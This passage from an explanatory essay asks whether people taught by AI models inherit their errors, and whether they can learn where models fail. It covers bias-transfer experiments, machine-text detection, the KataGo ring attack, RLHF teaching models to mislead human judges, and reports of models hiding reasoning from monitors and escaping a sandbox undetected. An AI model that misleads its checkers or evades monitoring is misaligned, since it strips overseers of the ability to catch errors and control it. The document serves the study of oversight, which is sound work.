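Tacit skill could also help with a feature like I87. Researchers could have radiologists practise on scans in which the feature is strong or weak until they can tell them apart, then find out which parts of the scans they respond to. Biederman and Shiffrar did something similar when they asked an expert to circle the important part of each chick. The skill would then be a step towards a description, which the researchers could check with software. If the radiologists never learned to tell the scans apart, the feature might depend on something people can't see.

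### Can trained people replace a deployed model?

The goal of microscope AI is for people to use what a model has learned instead of deploying the model. Tacit skill would achieve this if it let people do the model's job about as well as the model does.

The evidence so far suggests that learners don't match the accuracy of good models. Delavari and colleagues' participants matched a weak network but fell far short of the stronger ones, and the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of their final puzzles. These learners had minutes or hours of teaching, so more practice might narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that practice can close it.

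The model is also faster. A person who takes ten seconds per photograph would need about 280 hours to judge 100,000 photographs, while a computer could classify them in less than a day. The difference doesn't matter to a doctor who sees 20 patients, but it rules out using people to screen a whole country.

Trained people and models are more evenly matched on upkeep. Developers have to watch a model for changes in its data, as the kidney model in Toronto showed. People can lose a skill that they don't practise, and those who leave need replacing. Most scientists can't use microscope AI as specialists practise it, Sharkey and colleagues say, because it takes a rare combination of expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself. Training people has the advantage of needing those experts only once, to prepare a set of teaching examples that an ordinary instructor can then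 use.

The number of skills is a bigger problem. Suppose a radiologist practiced each of Holland and colleagues' 397 features for nearly 1,200 trials, the number Hegdé's subjects needed for breast cancer. At five seconds a trial, that would take about 660 hours. The real figure would be lower, because many of the features are familiar signs such as fluid in the abdomen. But she would still have to weigh hundreds of impressions against one another for every patient, which software does by arithmetic. Microscope AI was supposed to make AI agents unnecessary, and a general-purpose agent has far more abilities than this.

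Explicit knowledge has a better record than tacit skill of replacing the model. In the knot project, according to Davis, the natural slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, as well as the network did with all its inputs, so nobody needs that network any more. The five retinal measurements would do less well, since even the best combination of them would probably pick the right eye in only 62% to 65% of pairs. Microscope AI can therefore sometimes make a model unnecessary when it produces a formula or a measurement. No tacit skill has made a model unnecessary in this way, and such skills are realistically useful alongside a model or where people can't use one.

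Learning from examples that a model has chosen could also teach people errors or bad habits without their noticing, though this is an argument and not an experimental finding. One of Holland and colleagues' features combines hardened arteries with disease of the colon. With mixed features like this, they can't tell whether the mixture comes from the model, from their method of separating features or from patients who tend to have both conditions. A doctor would notice the two conditions at once in a written description, but if she learned the feature from its strongest examples, she might come to treat them as a single sign, and neither she nor her teacher would know. Similarly, examples of good negotiating tactics could teach a habit that people would reject if they saw it written down.

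Human teachers also pass on unexamined habits, as the laser builders did with their needlessly precise electrodes. A few dozen pictures probably can't convey much to someone who already knows her field. The worry is greater if many people learn from the same model, because they would all pick up the same habit and could not correct one another. Researchers could test whether a model passes on such habits by teaching one group with the model's examples and another with examples drawn at random from cases with known answers. They could then give both groups cases in which the intended feature appears without the features that usually accompany it.

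## Do people taught by a model inherit its errors?

A habit that people pick up from a model matters most for oversight when it is one of the model's own mistakes. Someone who checks a model's answers is useful only where the model is wrong and she is right. If she makes the same mistake as the model, the wrong answer goes through with her approval. The proportion of cases that get through in this way is

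undetected error = model's error rate × chance that the checker makes the same error on those cases

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. Carol shares 20% of its errors, so 2% of all cases go through as undetected errors. Dan shares 80% of them, so 8% go through. The two can still be equally accurate overall, as in this example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases:

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, checker wrong | 20 | 80 |
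| Model wrong, checker right | 80 | 20 |
| Model right, checker wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both right | 820 | 880 |

Carol and Dan are each right on 900 cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish between them. Carol disagrees with the model on 160 cases and Dan on only 40, and each is right in half of those disagreements. If the checker's answer is always final, accuracy is 90% with either of them, the same as with the model alone. Carol helps catch more errors than Dan when someone can settle the disagreements, for example with a biopsy. Settling hers would take 160 biopsies and leave 20 errors, while settling Dan's would take 40 and leave 80.

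People and models can share errors even if neither learned from the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of language models and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. It attributes this to the models having learned from the same news and public debate that had shaped the forecasters' views.

While using a model, people also tend to follow its wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. But they may have known the suggestions were wrong, or would have known if they had checked. To find out whether people have learned a model's errors, researchers have to take the model away and compare people who used it with people who didn't.

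### After the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this with a simulated medical test. Each picture was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells that stood for a tissue sample. Half of the participants learned that a patient has an invented disease if most of the cells are dark, and the other half learned that the patient has it if most are light.

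After some practice, one group classified 60 pictures, each with a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for 50 pictures and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Another group classified the same pictures without labels. In the first experiment, with 169 students, the group that saw the labels got an average of 2.2 of those ten pictures wrong, compared with 0.7 for the group without labels.

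The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 pictures that everyone classified without help. On the type of picture that the AI got wrong, people who had the AI's help misclassified 35% while they had it and 18% afterwards, compared with 6% and 5% for people who never had it.

In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without, and half of them started without it. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the kind of pictures it got wrong, and this fell only to 33% when they worked alone. Those who started alone misclassified 7% of these pictures, but this still rose to 37% when they began using the AI.

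The bias also spread to pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and the rule did not cover. People who had used the AI put these in the category its bias suggested 58% of the time in the second experiment and 74% in the third, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not yet used it.

Vicente and Matute think some learning took place, and that people weren't just taking time to get used to working alone again, because the errors hardly fell in the third experiment and the bias spread to a new kind of picture. The effect varied a lot between people. In the second experiment, the average error rate was 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which suggests that some people followed the AI on most of the cases it got wrong and others on hardly any.

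In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the dermatologist Joseph Kvedar praised the design of the experiments but pointed out that they involved no trained medical professionals or approved diagnostic software. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 86 medical students in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. On cases where the AI's advice was wrong, students who had its help made errors 35% of the time while using it and 26% afterwards, while students who worked without it made errors 1% of the time in both phases. The AI's good advice also seems to have had a small lasting benefit, because the students it had helped later made almost no errors on the other clear pictures, compared with about 2% for the unaided students. The study only partly answers Kvedar, since the students were in their first or third year and the disease was still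 invented.

### Do warnings help?

Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper on warnings reports three more experiments with the same kind of task. Participants classified 60 pictures with the AI's help and then 25 without it. The AI was again wrong on all ten pictures of one type, or 17% of the 60. The table shows how often participants misclassified that type. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

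| Experiment and group | People | Errors in first 60 pictures | Errors in last 25 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of the AI's advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% of the AI's advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned that AI can be biased and make errors | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
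| 3: warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, but never had the AI's help | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to stress an AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the evidence is weak. In the second half of the assisted phase, the group that had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the group that had read nothing about accuracy, while the group that had read "80% correct" did not. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other, and no groups differed significantly once the AI was off.

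The general warning roughly halved the errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was on. Warned people still made errors on 32% of the AI's bad cases, eight times the rate of people who worked alone.

The results after the AI was turned off are harder to interpret. Vicente and Matute say the warning reduced inherited bias, because the unwarned group's error rate (24%) was significantly different from that of people who had never used the AI (6%), but the warned group's (15%) was not. However, 15% is more than twice 6%, and that difference misses the usual 5% significance threshold only because the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. The warned and unwarned groups also didn't differ significantly in this phase. The warning may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it removed the bias.

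Warnings also had no clear effect on the pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure. So a checker can know roughly how often a model is wrong and still accept its wrong answers.

### Would a tacit skill be more exposed?

Participants in all these experiments had a rule they could state, and people who worked alone got nearly every picture right. Anyone who doubted a label could check it by comparing the two colours again. The experiments therefore show that a bias can get into an explicit task, but not what happens to a tacit skill.

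Someone who learns a skill entirely from a model should be more likely to inherit its errors. Suppose a woman never hears the rule and sees only pictures with the AI's labels. The AI calls a picture positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark and negative if 30% or fewer are. She will learn a cutoff somewhere between 30% and 40%, when the correct one is 50%. She will then repeat all of the AI's errors, and she won't notice anything odd in her training because the labels are consistent. She will also call pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells positive. The participants leaned the same way on those pictures, so some of them may have lowered their cutoff even though they knew the rule.

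She would probably inherit only systematic errors that have a visible cue. If the model made errors at random, most pictures that look alike would still have the right label, and she could learn from the majority. She could not copy an error that depends on something people can't see, such as a tiny variation in brightness.

Knowledge from other sources could protect a learner from a model's errors, but only if it bears on the case. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study knew a great deal about retinas but could not tell a man's from a woman's, so they could not have noticed a wrong label. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), an account of how people learn while checking an AI's answers, similarly argues that people can check an answer only if they know enough about the subject. It adds that beginners may not learn much from an assistant's mistakes when nobody explains what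 went wrong.

### Faces and moving dots

Judgments made at a glance are closer to tacit skill. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

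The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable (only 63% were correct). When a picture doesn't predict its label, a network makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common label. In an extreme version, the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it answered "sad" every time.

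Another 50 people then did the task with this classifier. On each trial they gave an answer before seeing the classifier's, and could then change it. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the classifier, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. By then they had taken on about three-quarters of its bias.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become significantly more biased. This could be because those answers were less biased or because they didn't come from an AI. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot showed another group the classifier's answers but said they came from a person. That group reached 55.3% in the last block, so people seem to have responded both to the classifier's stronger bias and to their belief that the answers came from an AI.

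A shift like this doesn't necessarily mean that people became worse at telling sad sets from happy ones. They may have become more inclined to say "sad" while their sensitivity (d-prime) stayed the same. This is still a problem for oversight, because the classifier and the people checking it would wrongly answer "sad" to many of the same sets.

In a second task, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked for 30 trials with each of three programs, and again gave their own estimate before they saw the program's. One program was always correct, one gave estimates that were on average 25 percentage points too high, and one made equally large errors in both directions.

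Participants' estimates were 0.6 points too high before they used any program and 2.7 points too high with the biased one. With the program that erred in both directions, they were 1.2 points too high, which is not significantly different from the initial 0.6. This supports the idea that people inherit systematic errors more easily than random ones. When 50 other people used only the biased program for five blocks, their bias grew over time and reached an average of about 5 points, a fifth of the program's bias.

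People also learned from the program that was always correct, and the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They thought this program had influenced them more than the biased one had, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. Asking checkers whether a model has biased them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Glickman and Sharot wrote the dot programs themselves, but they also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. People chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before looking at such pictures and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

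The changes seen in these experiments may not last. In the tasks with faces and dots, people kept seeing the AI's answers between their own judgments, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish whether the bias endures. Participants also knew what "sad" and "to the right" meant before they started. Even so, they took on part of a program's bias in judgments they could not have worked out by following a rule.

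### When models check models

If people may share a model's errors, it is tempting to have a second model do the checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show that the same problem can arise there. They start from a measure called error consistency, which works like Cohen's kappa but looks at whether two observers are right or wrong on the same cases:

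k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the proportion of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the proportion expected by chance given their accuracies. In the example at the start of this section, Carol and the model are both right or both wrong on 84% of cases. Two observers with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so Carol's k is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. For Dan the observed proportion is 96% and k is about 0.78. Comparing k therefore distinguishes Carol from Dan, which an accuracy test could not do.

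Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice questions so that it no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer. They then compared 130 language models available by early 2025. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and after allowing for their higher accuracy. The reason for this trend is unclear.

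Models also tend to favor similar models when judging answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and another developer's model as 67% correct, although the small model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

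The paper also reports a more hopeful result about learning from a faulty teacher. Across 15 tasks, the researchers trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the teacher's. A student can therefore do better than its teacher if it has relevant knowledge of its own. A person who learns a skill entirely from a model has much less independent knowledge to help them correct the model's mistakes.

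### Reducing shared errors

The most direct remedy is to train people on answers that don't come from the model. If the answers come from patients' records, a learner who repeats one of the model's errors finds out she was wrong. Hegdé's subjects learned to judge mammograms this way. The grandmasters in the chess study weren't corrected like this, because AlphaZero's own moves were the standard.

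True answers help only if the training set includes cases that the model gets wrong. In 1,200 random cases, a model with a 10% error rate would make about 120 errors, which is enough to learn from if they have something in common. But if the teacher uses only the examples that most strongly express one of the model's concepts, the model may get hardly any of them wrong.

It also seems sensible to hide the model's answer during training. Learners may benefit less from the true answer if they also see the model's, and the physicians in the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments saw both.

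After training, researchers should test learners on errors that the model is known to have made, because inherited errors may not be apparent from an overall score. The medical students who had used the biased AI later classified about 93% of the clear pictures correctly, but they still missed a quarter of the AI's errors. A test with 100 known errors would give a reasonable estimate of how often a learner repeats them. If she repeated 20, her true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

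People who have never learned from the model should take the same test. Some of the model's errors will be on cases that anyone would find hard, which learners would have got wrong anyway. If untaught people with similar accuracy repeat 15% of the model's errors and taught people repeat 40%, the extra 25 percentage points are a fair estimate of what teaching added. Researchers also need cases of similar difficulty that the model got right, because without them a checker who disagrees with everything would catch every error and appear skilled.

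Organisations can also keep some checkers away from the model entirely. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and Dan, who shares 80% of its errors, works with someone who shares only 20%. If the two miss errors independently, 10% × 80% × 20% = 1.6% of cases contain an error that gets past both. If Dan's colleague has instead learned exactly the same errors as Dan, the figure remains 8%, the same as if Dan worked alone.

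This separation has to cover daily work as well as formal lessons. The nurse practitioner described by Kwong and colleagues learned to anticipate a model that nobody had asked her to learn from. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study became biased just by seeing a program's answers after giving their own.

Independent checkers still need to be skilled at the task. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no cases will disagree with half of the model's errors, but also with half of its correct answers. For photographs with known answers, a hospital could train the checkers from patients' records alone. That is much harder when only the model has the knowledge and no independent answers exist. Everyone who can do the task then learned it from the model, so nobody has a separately learned skill to check it with.

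## Can people learn to notice when a model is wrong?

The grandmasters practised AlphaZero's best moves, and the ophthalmologists practised recognising features that came from a network, so both groups studied what a model had learned. Someone who checks a model also needs to know where it fails. They could learn this from examples too, if the examples were labelled "the model was right" or "the model was wrong" instead of "male" or "female".

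This kind of knowledge can help even a person who is worse at the task than the model. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures. It is right on 95% of the 800 bright ones and 60% of the 200 dark ones, or 880 in all. A checker is right on 80% of each kind, so she would get 800 right by herself. If she accepts the model's answers on the bright pictures and uses her own on the dark ones, together they get 760 + 160 = 920 right, more than either would alone.

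Anyone can see which pictures are dark, but a model's weak cases may be harder to recognise. The gain in accuracy is then

gain = h × w × (c − m₁) − f × (1 − w) × (m₂ − c)

Here w is the proportion of weak cases, c is the checker's accuracy, and m₁ and m₂ are the model's accuracy on weak and strong cases. She recognises a proportion h of the weak cases and mistakes a proportion f of the strong cases for weak ones. In the example, the gain is 0.04h − 0.12f, so she benefits only if h is more than three times f. She gains nothing with 75% hits and 25% false alarms, the level Hegdé's subjects had to reach on mammograms.

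If she is worse than the model even on its weak cases, c − m₁ is negative and replacing the model's answers with hers makes the results worse. She could still pass those cases to someone better.

### Lessons about a model's weak topics

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used chosen examples to try to teach people where an AI fails. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let the AI answer instead. The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know exactly what people ought to learn. They sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as films and soccer, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

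An algorithm picked nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. After answering each one, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting passages and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote down a lesson, which they could consult later. A correct lesson had the form "the AI is bad at soccer".

The test had 15 new questions, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. The score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, with 100 as perfect. The 50 people who had taken the lesson averaged 58.2, and 50 who hadn't taken it averaged 57.6. The comparison somewhat favors the untaught group, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

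The half of the taught group who wrote correct lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The lessons didn't necessarily cause the difference, since careful people may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

The questions that people handed to the AI are more revealing. Someone who handed questions over at random would have scored 46.7 on these. People with correct lessons scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7, so they did little better than chance at choosing when to rely on the AI. They did well on the questions they kept, scoring 73.9. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often failed to follow their own advice.

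People who wrote wrong or irrelevant lessons scored 50.0 on the questions they handed over. We would expect a higher score if they had learned the AI's weak topics tacitly, though with 25 people the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also had no group that practised without writing down lessons, so we can't tell whether the writing helped or hurt.

Half of the participants had failed to describe the AI's weak topics, so the next study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), had software describe those topics. The software first converted each case into a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. It then searched for regions where people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they did. A language model wrote a description of each region and revised it after being given counterexamples.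 In one trial of the method, the model described a region as "fruit" when it was given only examples from inside the region, and as "apple" when it was also given examples from outside.

The researchers tested the descriptions on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from a real image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Each group had about 50 people, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

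| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson and with advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with advice but no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lesson raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler lesson, which used regions found by another method, gave 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than no lesson. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that their regions taught people something beyond familiarity with the task. But accuracy after the two lessons differed by only 2.2 points, which is close to the standard error of the difference, so practice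 may account for much of the gain.

The lesson made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants, and it often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, so people already had a warning to be careful. The first reason fits the formula above, because people who get 53% right on their own probably can't improve on the model's answers even in many of its weaker subjects. Advice on each question seemed to do harm when people had not had the lesson, but that could be due to chance.

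Everyone in the traffic-light study, including the untaught group, also saw a card that listed the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph. The AI was right on only 62% of those with one to four traffic lights. This is hard to use, because a checker needs to recognise a sign of failure before she knows the answer, and a person who can count the traffic lights in a blurred photograph doesn't need the AI.

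Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because one used a simulated AI and the other used long-outdated models. More recent research on what people learn about a model's habits is mostly about writing.

### Recognising machine-written text

Recognising text written by a language model is a useful comparison for finding a model's errors, because people learn to do it by being around models, and researchers can check whether their answers are right. The two skills are different, though, since a machine-written article can be entirely true.

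In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles from publications such as *National Geographic* alongside machine-written articles with the same titles. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught an average of 57% of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five readers who often used models for writing or editing caught an average of 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. These rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. Nobody had trained the experienced readers or told them which answers were right.

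The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4. They also had wrong theories, such as that any fancy word is a sign of a machine and that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models do.

The five experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-written. The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles each reader caught, with false alarms in brackets.

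| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |

A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Voting worked well partly because the readers relied on different clues. One looked at whether quotations sounded natural, and another at how an article flowed. Only one noticed the names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah.

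These readers could say a lot about how they did it. They had to explain every answer, and 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", 36% mentioned sentence structure, including lists of exactly three things, and 24% mentioned a lack of originality.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that also tests how complete the readers' explanations were. Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list their clues, combined the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool anyone who followed the guidebook. If the guidebook had included every clue the readers used, and o1-pro had avoided them all, the readers should have had to guess. Four of the five still caught at least 87% of the articles.

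Part of the reason is that o1-pro did not remove every clue. But the readers also found new ones, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." and "Prof.". They had not thought to list every sign they could recognise, and could name more when they saw them in an article. In Collins's terms, this part of their skill was relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people can state once someone gives them a reason to.

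GPT-4o caught only 3% of the evasive articles, even with the guidebook to follow. This was a harsh test, because o1-pro had written those articles to defeat the same guidebook, but the result shows that the readers were doing more than applying the listed clues.

People can also learn the skill from feedback alone. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages each. Each pair had one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, both about 100 words long, and participants had to pick the human one. Half found out after each pair whether they had been right, and nobody suggested what to look for. The group with feedback became more accurate and better at judging when they were right. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

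Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that compared ways of teaching the skill. One group read instructions about which cues to trust, another saw examples with the cues explained, and a third compared labelled pairs with explanations. All three improved, but the improvement was significant only in the group that saw examples. This suggests that explaining cues works best alongside examples that illustrate them.

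### When the model changes

Readers 2 and 3 show how such a skill can go out of date. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models overuse and had never used Anthropic's Claude. With Claude's articles, Reader 2's false alarms rose from 0% to 30%. Three other readers who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles, so the problem was Reader 2's reliance on those words and not just unfamiliarity with Claude.

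Reader 3 did worse because they treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which did no harm until o1-pro began to use them. The proportion of articles they caught then fell from 93% to 17%, and to zero when o1-pro was trying to evade detection. The reader mentioned formality in none of their explanations for the two preceding sets, but in two-thirds of those for o1-pro. An auditor who had tested reader 3 on the first three sets would have had no warning of this drop. The written explanations made it possible to find the cause afterwards, and someone could have corrected the reader in a sentence. With a tacit skill, retraining on new examples would have been the only option.

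It is unclear whether experienced users can still recognise text from the newest models. The most advanced model Russell and colleagues tested, o1-pro, is two years old, and more recent studies have mostly tested ordinary readers. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected 9,164 judgments from 214 people on texts in ten genres. About 59% were correct, and people improved by only 0.1–0.2% with practice. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish human news articles from those of six models, some of them quite small. But these participants made only about two judgments each, so they had no chance to learn. Participants who reported expertise tended to be more accurate, which is consistent with Russell and colleagues' results.

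Machine-written text does still have recognisable features. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested language models on 36,427 documents and found that the best ones detect machine-written prose about as well as software built for the purpose. They can also give reasons and quote the passages that support them. People could therefore probably learn to recognise newer models, as long as the features are ones they can notice. There is less need for them to do so, however, when software can do the same job and point to its evidence. (A model's stated reasons need checking as much as a person's do, because they may not be what produced its answer.)

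### A weakness in KataGo

The clearest case of people learning a model's weakness comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat the engine KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was not otherwise good at Go. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late, and the attack could succeed even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

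One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. Learning where KataGo fails was enough for him to win, even though he had not become a better Go player than KataGo and had learned almost none of its skill at good play.

Little of this skill was tacit. A player can describe the plan in a sentence or two, and another player can check the board for a ring. Carrying out the plan takes practice, because the player has to arrange the stones without losing the game elsewhere, and some of that may be hard to put into words. But someone who only wanted to supervise KataGo would not need that part, because she could watch for rings and take over when one was in danger. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), people find such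 positions easy to play correctly.

A program, not a person using intuition, found the weakness by playing against KataGo over and over, and the description came later. This kind of search was possible because the rules of Go settle who has won, so it can't be used for tasks where the right answers are unknown.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attacks, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The researchers retrained their attacking program against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the newer attacks, and the researchers trained another program. It used a larger and more oblong ring than the original and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move.

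Memorising the shape of the first ring might not have been enough to beat these later versions, but a player who understood that KataGo misjudges rings in general would have known what to try next. An explicit description has an advantage over practice on examples here because it can suggest where else to look. Without such a description, KataGo learned from thousands of examples and still lost to a variation on them.

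### What an unexplained alarm can do

A model may also change in response to the people who judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. A checker's intuition is especially vulnerable if her own verdicts are used in training, because the model learns to avoid whatever makes her suspicious. She wouldn't notice the change, since the remaining errors look fine to her.

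Even if a checker is good at spotting faulty reports, her flags leave others much to do when she can't say what prompted them. Suppose she is as good at this as Russell and colleagues' experienced readers were at spotting machine-written articles, so she catches 93% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 3.3% of sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 reports are faulty, she flags 93 of them and about 327 sound ones, so only 22% of her flags are correct. A colleague can confirm or dismiss a flag in a minute if the checker can say "the total on page 4 is wrong", but somebody has to go through the whole report if she can only say that something seems off.

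Developers also can't tell from her alarm what to correct. Once an investigation has confirmed enough of her alarms, they could look for what the faulty cases have in common or train the model on them. But KataGo's developers had the exact positions in which it failed, and those weren't enough to fix the problem.

An alarm that only starts an investigation would still be useful, because other ways of monitoring AI systems are becoming less reliable. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that some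 are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. It puts the limit for models tested earlier at about six minutes. When a model writes down no working, a monitor has no reasoning to read.

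In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. One model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

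AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring is meant to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attempts to break the rules, and that an alarm can lead to human review. People who have learned a model's habits could help with that review, or could check a sample of the cases that raised no alarm. But reading articles of under 1,000 words is much easier than following an agent through a long series of technical steps, and none of the experiments on teaching people where a model fails used such a long technical task.

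Researchers could find out by having people practise on records of agents' actions, with feedback on whether each record contained a confirmed violation. They should then test these people on records from a newer model and compare them with people who had instead read a list of warning signs. The most useful score would be how many violations people catch that the automatic monitor missed, together with how many harmless records they flag.
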